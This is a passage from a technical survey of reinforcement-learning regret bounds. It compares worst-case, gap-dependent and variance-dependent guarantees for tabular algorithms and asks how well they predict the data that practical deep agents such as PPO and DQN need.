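| UCBVI (2017) | √(H³SAK) + H³S²A | HS²A | S³AH³ | 3.5 million |
| MVP, modified (2023) | √(H³SAK) | HS²A | 1 | 1 |
| Optimistic Q-learning, simple bonus (2018) | √(H⁵SAK) | HSA | never | never |
| Optimistic Q-learning, variance-based bonus (2018) | √(H⁴SAK) + √(H⁹S³A³) | HSA | never | never |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | √(H³SAK) + S²A^(3/2)H^(33/4)K^(1/4) | HSA | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁶ |
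| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage (2021) | √(H³SAK) + H⁶SA | HSA | SAH⁹ | 103 billion |
| UCBMQ (2021) | √(H³SAK) + H⁴SA | HS²A | SAH⁵ | 5 million |
| Agrawal and Jia, corrected and converted to episodes | H²S√(AK) | HS²A | never | never |
| OPSRL (2022) | √(H³SAK) + H³S²A | HS²A | S³AH³ | 3.5 million |

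## How much easier than the worst case are ordinary problems?

In the hard environment behind the lower bound, the best action's advantage shrinks as the number of episodes K grows. In an ordinary environment, the differences between actions stay fixed, and once the agent has enough data to detect them, its regret can grow as slowly as log K.

### Gaps and logarithmic regret

The suboptimality gap of an action is the amount an agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

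Δₕ(s, a) = V⋆ₕ(s) − Q⋆ₕ(s, a).

In the Low/High environment, waiting in Low has a gap of 0.5 at step 1 and 0.2 at step 2, and climbing has a gap of 0.2 at step 3. A policy's loss is the expected sum of the gaps along its path, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for always waiting and ¼ × 0.2 = 0.05 for always climbing.

The logarithm comes from the need to avoid giving up on an action too early. Suppose one arm of a two-armed bandit has an average reward Δ lower than the other. If the gambler wrongly abandons the better arm, the loss grows in proportion to K, so the probability of this mistake must be kept to about 1/K. That requires evidence of order log K. Each pull of the worse arm adds evidence of order Δ² and loses Δ in average reward, so the gambler needs about (log K)/Δ² pulls, for a total loss of about (log K)/Δ.

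For two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, the gap-dependent regret rate over K rounds is (log K)/Δ, while the worst-case rate is √(2K). With Δ = 0.1, the gap-dependent rate falls below the worst-case rate after about 3,300 rounds, and after a million rounds it is 138 compared with 1,414. With Δ = 0.01, it falls below only after about 950,000 rounds.

### A logarithmic bound for MDPs

In an MDP, an action's gap depends on the values of later states, which the agent also has to learn. Earlier logarithmic regret bounds therefore assumed that the agent would keep visiting every state, or held only after a number of episodes that could be exponential. Simchowitz and Jamieson proved a logarithmic bound without either restriction for StrongEuler, a slightly modified version of EULER, in environments with stage-independent transitions.

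Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that are optimal at some step, and Δmin the smallest positive gap anywhere. For every other pair, let Δ(s, a) be its smallest gap over all steps. Up to constants and smaller logarithms, and with high probability for every K,

Regret(K) ≤ H³ log K × [Σ 1/Δ(s, a) + Z/Δmin] + H⁴SA × max(S, H),

where the sum runs over the pairs that are never optimal.

The proof ignores an inferior action's bonus once it falls below about Δ/(4H), where Δ is the action's gap. An optimistic agent takes such an action only if its overestimates at this step and later ones add up to at least Δ. If this step contributes less than the cutoff, later steps contribute nearly all of the total, and the proof can assign the loss to them. With a next-state variance of σ² and a logarithmic factor L, the bonus after n tries is σ√(L/n), which falls to Δ/(4H) after 16H²σ²L/Δ² tries. By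 then the bonuses have added up to about 8Hσ²L/Δ, which is of order H³L/Δ when σ² is of order H². Optimal actions have no gap, so the proof uses a cutoff of Δmin/(2H) for them, where Δmin is the smallest positive gap.

Suppose that in each of the yardstick's ten states the same action is best at every step, always by 0.5. The bracket is then 10/0.5 + 10/0.5 = 40, and the first term of the bound is 69,120 log K. StrongEuler also has a worst-case bound, with leading term H√(SAK) × log K. The table compares these terms without constants.

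| Episodes K | Worst-case bound | All gaps 0.5 | All gaps 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49,000 | 637,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1 million | 741,000 | 955,000 | 9.5 million |
| 100 million | 9.9 million | 1.3 million | 12.7 million |
| 10 billion | 124 million | 1.6 million | 15.9 million |

If all gaps equal Δ, the bounds cross at K = H⁴SA/Δ², which is 1.7 million episodes for gaps of 0.5 and 166 million for gaps of 0.05. Both bounds also contain the burn-in term, about 5 million here before logarithms, so the crossing matters little in practice while that term dominates.

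The full theorem can interpolate between the two bounds by applying the √K rate to actions with small gaps and the 1/Δ rate to the rest, so a near-tie never pushes the bound above the worst case. But if a single gap in the example falls to 0.001, the Z/Δmin term improves on the worst case only after about 207 billion episodes.

### Why optimism pays for the smallest gap

Simchowitz and Jamieson show that the optimistic algorithms of the time can't avoid adding 1/Δmin to their regret for every optimal action, even when only one gap is small.

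The example has two steps. At the first, one action leads to a random state on the right and the other to a random state on the left, with S states on each side. At the second, one action gives an average reward of ½ + ε on the right and ½ on the left, and the other always gives zero reward. The only small gap between actions is therefore ε, at the first step.

To compare the two sides, an agent needs only the average reward on each, which it could estimate from about 1/ε² visits. An optimistic agent adds a separate bonus for every state. After n visits to the left, each state there has been visited only about n/S times, so its bonus is of order √(S/n), and the left side keeps looking better until n reaches about S/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 states on each side and ε = 0.001, the agent goes left 100 million times and loses 100,000 units of reward, while an agent that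 pooled its data would lose about 1,000.

In 2021, Xu, Ma and Du proposed AMB, an algorithm that avoids this penalty in many environments by keeping upper and lower estimates and using them to eliminate inferior actions. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, found that the algorithm truncated its value updates in a way that broke a step of the proof, and that the proof compared random estimates with the wrong expectations. They repaired the algorithm and improved the bound for ordinary optimistic Q-learning, which had been H⁶SA/Δmin times a logarithm. In the best case, with only one inferior action and only at the last step, the dependence on the gap falls to H⁵/Δmin, which is lower by a factor of HSA, or 240 in the yardstick environment.

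### The least exploration that suffices

These bounds apply to particular algorithms. In *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021) studied the minimum regret in a given environment for any algorithm that does reasonably well in all environments. Without that condition the minimum would be zero, because an algorithm could happen to play the optimal policy from the start.

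A good agent spends most of its episodes on optimal policies. These episodes add no regret, and their data eventually rule out any environment that differs from the true one along the paths those policies take. The remaining alternatives match the true environment on those paths but have different optimal policies. To rule them out, the agent has to try actions off those paths, even though it expects to lose reward by doing so.

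Let ηₕ(s, a) × log K be the number of times the agent tries action a in state s at step h. The lower bound is log K times the smallest possible value of

Σ ηₕ(s, a) Δₕ(s, a), where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps,

subject to two conditions. For every alternative environment, the evidence has to be sufficient:

Σ ηₕ(s, a) × KLₕ(s, a) ≥ 1,

where KLₕ(s, a) is the KL divergence between the true environment and the alternative for one observation there. The visits must also be possible. The number of visits to a state at one step has to equal the number of transitions into it from the step before:

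Σₐ ηₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) ηₕ₋₁(s′, a′), where the second sum runs over s′ and a′.

(The theorem assumes that all optimal policies visit each state with the same probability. The condition with 1 on the right applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of K.)

A tree with seven states and two actions shows why the second condition matters. The agent moves from the root to one of four leaves and takes one of two actions there. It knows the layout but not the rewards, which are noisy with variance 1. One leaf action has a mean reward of ε, and every other action has a mean reward of zero.

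Only three wrong actions have a positive gap: the two wrong turns on the way to the good leaf and the wrong action at that leaf. In the other leaves all actions are equally good, so their gaps are zero. But the agent has to take a wrong turn to reach those leaves, and every such episode adds ε to the regret. Excluding each of the seven wrong leaf actions takes 2 log K/ε² visits, so the total regret is 14 log K/ε. Without the condition on visits, the agent could explore the other leaves without regret, and the lower bound would be only 6 log K/ε. With 12 levels and 4,095 states, the bound is at least 8,190 log K/ε with the condition and 24 log K/ε without it.

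### When the smallest gap does not matter

Tirinzoni and colleagues make the tree easy by adding a reward of κ, which is at least 2ε, for one action at a leaf in the second half of the tree. The good action in the first half is still better than its neighbours by only ε, so the smallest gap is unchanged. But once the agent knows the rewards to within κ/2, it can dismiss the first half without finding out which action there is best.

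The lower bound is now at most 12SA log K/κ. In the seven-state tree with κ = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 168 log K, while the sum of the inverse gaps is at least 2,000.

UCBVI achieves this dependence on κ. Tirinzoni and colleagues bound its regret by 4H⁴SA × log(4SAHK²) divided by the smallest policy gap, apart from lower-order terms. A policy gap is the difference in value between the optimal policy and a worse one. It shrinks when the agent rarely reaches the state where the worse policy errs, so policy gaps aren't always the better measure. In the Low/High environment, the smallest action gap is 0.2, but a policy that errs only at step 3 has a policy gap of 0.05.

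Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, define a gap for each action using the same idea. In their example, a self-driving car runs a red light at a crowded junction and can then only slightly affect the severity of the crash by steering. A good agent has to learn to stop at the light, but it doesn't have to learn how best to steer after running it.

An action's return gap is the larger of two quantities. The first is its ordinary gap. The second is the loss that a policy accumulates up to and including that action, given that it has made at least one mistake by then, divided by H and minimized over policies. If an agent can reach and take the action only through optimal choices, the return gap is zero and the action does not contribute to the bound.

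Suppose the first decision is between a return of 0.501 and a second decision that pays 0.001 or nothing. The ordinary gaps are 0.5 and 0.001, and their inverses add up to 1,002. The return gap of the worst final action is about (0.5 + 0.001)/2 ≈ 0.25, so the corresponding sum is only about 6. Dann and colleagues prove that StrongEuler's regret is at most of order

Σ σ²(s, a)/return gap(s, a) × log K,

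plus terms that depend less strongly on the gaps, where σ²(s, a) is the variance of the reward plus the optimal value of the next state. The algorithm hasn't changed, only the analysis. They also show that optimism still falls short of the lower bound in some deterministic environments with several optimal policies, by a factor of up to S.

Nobody has found a simple and computationally efficient algorithm that matches the lower bound in general, because the set of alternatives is hard to search. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* proposes a partial solution. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment from its posterior. If the optimal policy for that environment is also optimal in the agent's estimated environment, the agent plays it. Otherwise, it plays a fixed exploratory policy. In the long run, the agent's regret is at most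 log K times the regret of one exploratory episode, divided by the evidence that episode provides against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. If an exploratory episode has a regret of 0.5 and provides evidence of 0.01, the bound is 50 log K. Choosing a good exploratory policy remains a problem, since a poor one can make the bound very large.

### Environments with little randomness

Gap-dependent bounds go to infinity as the gaps shrink to zero, but variance-dependent bounds stay finite and help even when several actions are nearly tied. EULER's leading term is √(𝒱SAT), where 𝒱 is the largest variance of a single step. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, 𝒱 is zero and regret no longer grows as √K.

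For that case, Zanette and Brunskill prove a regret bound of order SAH², up to logarithms. In the yardstick environment this is 2,880 regardless of the number of episodes, and the worst-case rate of 54√K exceeds it after 2,880 episodes. An algorithm built for deterministic environments has to try each action once in each state, which adds at most about SAH = 240 to the regret.

Randomness can also be harmless. If the agent's actions don't influence the next state, as in the Heads/Tails example, the values of possible next states differ by at most 1, and EULER's leading term is √(SAT), or about 15√K in the yardstick environment. A well-known chain with N states and N steps also has very little variance, although ε-greedy exploration can take exponentially long on it. EULER's leading term there is √(NAK), a factor of N below the worst case.

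Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, sharpened these results for stage-independent transitions and a total reward of at most 1. Their algorithm MVP-V has a regret of order

√(Var × SAK) + NSA,

up to logarithms, where N is now the largest number of states to which one action can lead. Var is the smaller of two measures. One is the variance of the next state's optimal value, added up over the steps of an episode and averaged over the agent's actual episodes. The other is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy. Either can be small while the other is large.

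In a deterministic environment Var is 0 and N is 1, so the bound is SA, which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors. For the yardstick's sizes SA is 20, while the second term of EULER's general bound is about 100,000 under the same scaling. Zhou and colleagues count mazes, route-finding and Atari games among the problems one can treat as deterministic.

The leading term of MVP-V's regret bound falls by a factor of ten when the variance is 0.01 instead of 1. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) proves a lower bound with the same square-root dependence on variance in a related setting, where losses can be random or adversarial.

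### Combining gaps and variance

*Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the modified MVP benefits from large gaps and low variance at once. For stage-dependent transitions, its bound replaces the factor of at least H³ in earlier gap-dependent bounds with H² or a measure of variance, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithms. If all gaps in the yardstick environment are 0.5, this lowers the gap-dependent part from about 829,000 log K to 69,000 log K. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that the part for inferior actions cannot be improved, except in its logarithms.

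The variance measure has to cover states the agent rarely reaches. Suppose the agent reaches a state once in 1,000 episodes and an action there has a gap of 0.1. Ruling out the action takes about 100 log K visits, or 100,000 log K episodes. The state adds little regret in a short run, but in a long enough run it adds as much as a state the agent visits in every episode.

For linear MDPs, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid factors of H³ and log K in its regret. The result holds only when the number of episodes, K, is at least (dH³/Δmin²)², where d is the number of features. With 20 features, a horizon of 12 and a smallest gap of 0.5, that is about 19 billion episodes.

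Low expected regret can also conflict with protection against rare but very large regret. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* studies a version of UCBVI whose squared bonuses grow like K^α instead of log K. A larger α makes such regret less likely, but the bound on expected regret grows like K^α/Δmin, so at α = ½ the bound grows like √K even in an easy environment.

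### What the user has to know

StrongEuler and MVP-V, like EULER, don't need the gaps or variances as inputs. The user does have to choose δ, and StrongEuler's bound on expected regret also requires knowing the length of the run.

Prior knowledge can still help. For agents that act without resets, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* compares algorithms that are given the bias span with those that aren't. The bias span measures how much the starting state can change long-run total reward. With a span of 100, 10 states and 2 actions, an algorithm given the span has a burn-in term of order 20,000. No algorithm can guarantee a burn-in term below the order of 200,000 without being given the span.

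A gap-dependent bound is hard to calculate because the gaps are differences between optimal values, so anyone who knows them has already solved the environment. Estimating the gaps doesn't help much, because distinguishing a gap of Δ from zero takes about 1/Δ² tries, roughly as many as the agent needs to learn which action is better.

The family of environments used to prove the minimax lower bound includes one, environment 0, where every policy is optimal and regret is therefore zero. The other 32 environments force an average regret of thousands over a million episodes. A short trial isn't enough to distinguish the easiest environment in the family from the hardest.

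Low variance is easier to establish in advance. For example, the designer of a simulator may know that it is deterministic, and can then calculate EULER's bound from S, A and H before the agent acts.

Results from a similar environment are a weaker guide. In the seven-state tree with κ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the lower bound is at most 168 log K. Removing only the reward κ raises the bound to at least 14,000 log K.

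## Do the bounds predict how much data practical agents need?

The bounds predict practical data needs poorly, and their estimates can be too low or too high. Algorithms with optimal worst-case rates often learn slowly in small tabular problems, sometimes more slowly than algorithms with weaker guarantees, mostly because of large constants and cautious exploration bonuses. Deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks and have no such guarantees, solve environments with millions of states in far fewer steps than worst-case theory requires. They can do this because common test environments are much easier than the worst case and because neural networks generalise from one state to another.

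### When the guarantees start to apply

In the yardstick environment with δ = 0.05, the 2017 bound for UCBVI-BF falls below the trivial limit HK only after about 7.9 billion episodes. At one episode per second, that would take 250 years. At that point, the bound's second term, 2500H²S²AL², makes up about 95% of its value. The leading term alone would fall below HK after about 15 million episodes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many applications may offer far less data than UCBVI's burn-in requires.

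Drago and colleagues also refined this bound, changing the constant on the leading term from 30 to 24e ≈ 65 and the constant on the second term from 2,500 to 616e ≈ 1,674. The leading constant rises only because they include a factor of e that they believe the original lacks. With that factor, the original constants would be about 82 and 6,796.

Newer algorithms do not always have more useful bounds at this size. *Quantile of Means* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2026) replaces the exploration bonus with an ensemble, a popular device in deep reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, VIBE, minimises losses instead of maximising rewards. For every state, action and step, VIBE assigns its observations to B batches in rotation, estimates the future loss separately from each batch, and acts on the 1/65 quantile of these estimates. The spread between batches makes this quantile optimistic, so the agent needs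 no formula for its uncertainty.

VIBE's regret matches the lower bound for stage-dependent transitions up to logarithmic factors, but it uses a large number of batches. For a million episodes in the yardstick environment, B, the number of batches, is 622 and the quantile is the tenth-lowest estimate. An empty batch gives an estimate of zero loss, so a state-action pair keeps the best possible value at a given step until the agent has tried it there 613 times. Trying all 20 pairs that often at one step takes at least 12,260 episodes.

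| Bound, with δ = 0.05 | Falls below HK after |
|---|---|
| EQO (2025) | 30 million episodes |
| UCBVI with the simple bonus, refined constants | 210 million |
| UCBVI-BF, refined constants | 5.7 billion |
| UCBVI-BF as printed in 2017 | 7.9 billion |
| UCBVI-BF of 2017 with the factor of e restored | 24 billion |
| VIBE (2026), stage-dependent transitions | 4.4 trillion |

### Optimal algorithms in small tables

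The order in this table is a poor guide to which algorithm learns faster. Drago and colleagues ran UCBVI and MVP in random environments with 3 states, 3 actions and episodes of 5 or 10 steps, for 100,000 or a million episodes. MVP and UCBVI with the simple bonus began to show sublinear regret only in the million-episode runs. UCBVI-BF did much better in every setting.

The bounds rank the two versions of UCBVI in the opposite order. With 10 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the 2017 bound for the simple bonus is about 48 times the largest possible regret, and the bound for UCBVI-BF is about 430 times. The variance-based bonus in UCBVI-BF needs a correction because the variance of V⋆ is unknown, and the proof allows for far more regret from that correction than the agent incurs.

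The second test was RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which the agent moves along a chain of states representing a river. Swimming left always works and earns a tiny reward at the left end. Swimming right goes against the current and often fails, but the reward at the right end is far larger. With 5 states and 10 steps, both versions of UCBVI-BF reached clearly sublinear regret. MVP did not within the experiment, even though Drago and colleagues had removed the parts of its bonus that this setting does not require and let it pool its observations from all steps.

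MVP has the better guarantee, since its modified version needs no burn-in with stage-dependent transitions. But the main term of its bonus has a constant of about 51, compared with 2 in the refined UCBVI-BF. If the variance and logarithmic factor are the same, MVP has to try an action about 650 times as many times before that term becomes equally small.

Constants also affect measured regret more than they affect the leading term of the bound. The refinement reduces the main term of UCBVI-BF's bonus by a factor of √2 and the leading term of its regret bound by a factor of 5/4, but it reduced the measured regret by a factor of 1.87.

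Lee and Oh tested EQO on larger versions of RiverSwim, from 10 states and 40 steps up to 40 states and 160 steps. They compared it with UCRL2, UCBVI-BF, EULER, ORLC and MVP over 100,000 episodes, with all parameters set to their theoretical values. ORLC kept up with EQO in the smallest environment but fell behind in larger ones. In the largest, only EQO learned at all. Lee and Oh remark that many algorithms with optimal rates often do worse than UCRL2, whose regret bound has an extra factor of √S.

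EQO's success does not follow from its regret bound either. For 40 states, 160 steps and 100,000 episodes, that bound is more than 2,000 times the largest possible regret. EQO benefits from a smaller bonus, which no longer has to cover the whole estimation error.

Two other comparisons in the paper suggest that caution is the main problem. All the algorithms improved considerably when Lee and Oh capped each value at the number of steps left in the episode instead of at H and scaled the bonuses to match, though they do not claim that every proof still holds after this change. They also point out that RLSVI, which explores by adding noise to the rewards, needs noise HSA times larger for a worst-case guarantee than for a Bayesian one, a factor of 240 in the yardstick environment. The version with less noise usually performs much better in reasonable environments.

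### Deep agents that explore at random

Two common deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN (deep Q-network) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), do not use exploration bonuses. DQN replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network and usually explores by ε-greedy. PPO trains a network that outputs action probabilities and explores by sampling from them.

They do not start with optimistic values either (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020, *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*). A new network outputs values near zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are nonnegative. Starting the network with high outputs does not help for long, because training on a few states also changes the values of states the agent has never visited.

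Rashid and colleagues therefore add a separate bonus of C/(N + 1)^M to the network's output, where N is the number of tries and C and M are constants. When values are stored in a table and M is at least 1, their algorithm has the same regret rate as optimistic Q-learning. In large environments the agent has to approximate N, for example by grouping similar states. The method improved on ordinary bonuses in games with rare rewards, but most deep agents work without it.

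In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments, to find out when random exploration is enough. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from the game collection Procgen and 33 from the gridworld collection MiniGrid. They enumerated every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, to calculate the optimal policy and the theoretical bounds exactly. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, because longer ones would have had too many states.

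PPO and DQN were then trained for 5 million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. At least one of them succeeded in 119, and both failed in the other 36.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well each bound ranked the environments by the number of steps PPO needed. In a deterministic environment, an optimistic algorithm such as R-MAX needs at most SAH steps, or one episode for each action in each state. (They write this as SAT, with T for the length of an episode.) Two further bounds assume random exploration. One uses the covering length, which is the number of episodes a random agent needs to try every action in every state at least once, with probability at least ½. The other uses the effective planning window, which is how many steps ahead an agent must consider rewards to identify the best action.

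| Predictor of PPO's data needs | Rank correlation | Typical error | Accuracy in predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about HA^H/2 | 0.24 | factor of 72 billion | 63% |
| Optimistic exploration, SAH | 0.26 | factor of 20 | 67% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | factor of 6.3 million | 72% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | factor of 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | factor of 31 | 86% |
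| Number of steps DQN needed | 0.77 | factor of 2.3 | 85% |

The correlations and typical errors cover only environments that PPO solved. Always predicting success would be right in 61% of cases, so SAH adds little to predicting whether PPO will succeed. Its typical error is smaller than that of the effective horizon, but it is nearly useless for telling hard environments from easy ones. S, A and H are therefore poor predictors of how well commonly used agents will perform. This does not refute the bound, because the bound applies to agents that explore systematically, which PPO does not do.

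### The effective horizon

The best predictor in the table comes from the surprising observation that an agent can often act optimally by calculating the Q-values of the policy that always acts at random, and then always taking the action with the highest value. This is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO solved 80 of those 104 (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the observation into an algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy):

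```
Input: look-ahead k, number of trials m

For h = 1, ..., H:
    For each sequence of k actions:
        Repeat m times:
            Play the actions already chosen for steps 1, ..., h−1
            Play the k actions of the sequence
            Act at random until the episode ends
        Average the total reward from step h onwards
    Choose for step h the first action
        of the sequence with the highest average
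```

The environment is deterministic, so a fixed list of actions is a complete policy. GORP plays m episodes for each of the A^k sequences at each of the H steps, which makes H²A^k m steps in all. One can write this as H²A^(Hₑ) with

Hₑ = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest Hₑ for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least ½. It replaces H in the exponent of the worst-case bound.

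In the chain with the states On-track and Lost, the effective horizon depends strongly on when rewards arrive. If each of the 12 correct actions gives a reward of 1, one trial per action is enough, because a correct action yields a total of at least 1 and a wrong one yields nothing. Then k = 1, m = 1 and the effective horizon is 1, so GORP needs 24 episodes. If the only reward comes at the end, random play after a correct first action finds it about once in 2,048 trials, and the effective horizon rises to about 12, the full length of the episode.

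Delaying rewards does not by itself make the task harder. If the agent still earns 1 per correct action but receives the whole sum at the end, the total rewards are the same, so the effective horizon stays at 1. The effective planning window, however, grows to 12 because it ignores any rewards that come after it.

The number of states can also make the bound much higher than the number of steps an agent needs. If every wrong action in the first version led to new states instead of Lost, the chain would become a tree with 4,095 states. The bound SAH would be about 98,000 steps, while GORP would still need only 288.

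GORP must look ahead more than one step when the action with the highest average return under random play is not optimal. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 0.6, while another leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0. The second action averages 0.5 under random play, so GORP with k = 1 picks the first. With k = 2, it tries both follow-up actions and finds the reward of 1.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with 3 actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues bound the effective horizon there at 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps. This estimate is much closer, but still more than a hundred times what either algorithm needed.

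The effective horizon has been less consistent at predicting how much extra intermediate rewards speed up learning. In 77 modified MiniGrid environments, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for PPO, compared with 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35. Calculating the effective horizon exactly also requires the full table, which is unavailable in most applications.

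Lee and Oh later used two BRIDGE tables, with 198 and 169 states, to compare algorithms for tabular learning. They chose these two because most of the Atari and MiniGrid environments were either too large for tabular learning or so simple that a greedy policy did best. They added random actions, tuned the size of every algorithm's bonus and ran 5,000 episodes, in which EQO was competitive. In theory, EQO would reach its optimal rate in the Freeway table only after about S³A = 23 million episodes, and its guarantee does not cover a bonus tuned in this way.

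*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the result. It suggests that deep reinforcement learning behaves roughly like a simpler method that conditions a model of past behaviour on success. This method chooses each action as if its later actions would follow the old behaviour. In small deterministic environments, the mismatch between the assumed and actual later actions was often large where the effective horizon was large. The evidence supports the earlier finding but does not extend it to realistic environments.

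### Random transitions and unseen states

GORP has to return to exactly the same state many times, which is often impossible when transitions are random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replace GORP's averages with regression. Their algorithm, SQIRL, follows the steps it has already learned and then acts at random. It trains a neural network to predict the total reward that follows, and uses this network to choose actions. For k above 1, it also improves the predictions with k − 1 rounds of Bellman updates.

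The tests of SQIRL used the BRIDGE environments with "sticky" actions, where the previous action repeats with probability 25%. Of the 155 environments, PPO solved 96, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

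SQIRL is a tool for explanation, not a practical competitor to PPO or DQN. The tests covered every k from 1 to 5 in each environment and included a search for the smallest m that worked, so SQIRL had far more tuning than the other two. It also failed in some environments that PPO or DQN solved, so the effective horizon doesn't explain all of their success.

Its guarantee is also fragile, because a single near-tie between actions in an unimportant state can make the bound very large. The stochastic effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest difference, across all states and steps, between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions after the look-ahead. With total rewards up to 1, three actions and k = 1, the bound includes a factor of 300 when Δ is 0.1 and 30,000 when Δ is 0.01.

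The number of states drops out at the regression step. In a table, two Atari screens that differ by one pixel are unrelated states, but a neural network usually gives them almost the same value. The amount of data an agent needs therefore depends on how many states it must learn about separately, which can be smaller than S, the number of states that can occur.

In linear models, the number of features d replaces S. An algorithm from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the bonus

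β√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

where φ lists the features of the state and action, Σ summarises the features the agent has observed so far, and β sets the scale. The bonus is small for a state the agent has never visited if its features resemble a combination of familiar ones. If every state-action pair had a feature of its own, the bonus would shrink like 1/√n, as in a table.

The 2024 paper lists the corresponding data requirements when total reward is at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, finding a policy within ε of the optimum takes about HSA/ε² steps in a tabular MDP and H²d²/ε² in a linear MDP. With a million states, 2 actions, 12 steps per episode, 40 features and ε = 0.1, that is 2.4 billion steps for the tabular MDP and 23 million for the linear one. In the convention used for the tabular rates, the linear result corresponds to regret of d√(H³K), so d replaces √(SA).

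This saving depends on a strong assumption, because the transition probabilities themselves must be linear in the features. Without any assumption about similarity, large environments can be hopeless. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any A and H, and for every algorithm, some deterministic environment requires at least

H(⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1) steps

for an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and the states give no clue to which. For 2 actions and 12 steps the bound is 24,564 steps, and it roughly doubles with each additional step of the horizon.

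Neural networks fall between these cases. SQIRL's guarantee requires only that the network predict well on new data from the distribution it was trained on, which networks usually do. The theory of systematic exploration with bonuses still assumes linear or similarly simple structure, so it does not cover the networks that practical agents use.

### Two hours of play

The Atari 100K benchmark tests how much an agent can learn from little data. The agent gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. Researchers usually report the interquartile mean, which limits the influence of outliers by averaging only the middle half of all scores.

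MeanQ-BBF, the agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), averages the value estimates of five copies of an earlier agent, BBF. It reached an interquartile mean score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for BBF under the same conditions. Both agents made two updates per step instead of BBF's usual eight. Making a single BBF network about five times larger lowered the score to 0.72, so the gain came from averaging out errors and not from size alone. MeanQ-BBF needed about eight times as much computation.

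None of this required better exploration. BBF gets more out of each observation by training on it repeatedly, and also learns to predict its own internal representation of future states. MeanQ-BBF uses its ensemble to reduce noise, whereas VIBE uses one to create optimism. This partly explains why five members are enough for MeanQ-BBF while VIBE needs hundreds.

Such results should be impossible by the standards of tabular theory, because an agent can visit at most 100,000 states in 100,000 steps, which is 1% of an environment with ten million. But the benchmark was designed to exclude games that need advanced exploration or memory, so it provides no evidence about the environments for which optimistic algorithms were designed.

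Scores also vary widely between games and between runs, which the average doesn't show. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces an agent of that name, reports that the agent scored 35 in Bank Heist, while another agent, DreamerV3, scored 398. In Breakout, NASDAQ scored 17 and DreamerV3 scored 10. For a third agent, SPR, the 95% confidence interval in Bank Heist is 34 to 432, based on five training runs.

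An agent that reaches human-level scores can still have high regret. If a better policy exists and the agent stays at the human level, its regret grows in proportion to K, however quickly it reached that level.

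## What does a regret guarantee leave out when conditions are new?

The regret theorems hold for every environment of a given size, including ones the agent has never seen, so in one sense they already cover new conditions. But they assume that the environment stays the same from one episode to the next, that the agent returns to the start after each episode, that it observes its state, that the rewards are correct and lie in a known range, and that the agent keeps learning and exploring for as long as it acts. Any of these assumptions can fail in an unfamiliar setting. Even when they all hold, the theorems limit only the total loss, not when it occurs.

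### Hidden states, wrong rewards and agents that stop learning

Suppose an agent starts each one-step episode in one of two rooms that look the same, each with equal probability. In one room, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent's average reward is ½ whatever it does, which is ½ less per episode than a policy that can tell the rooms apart would get, and more episodes don't reduce this gap. In longer episodes, earlier observations may help predict the next one, in which case the observations don't form an MDP and the theorems don't apply. Chen and colleagues note that sharp results exist only for relatively basic settings.

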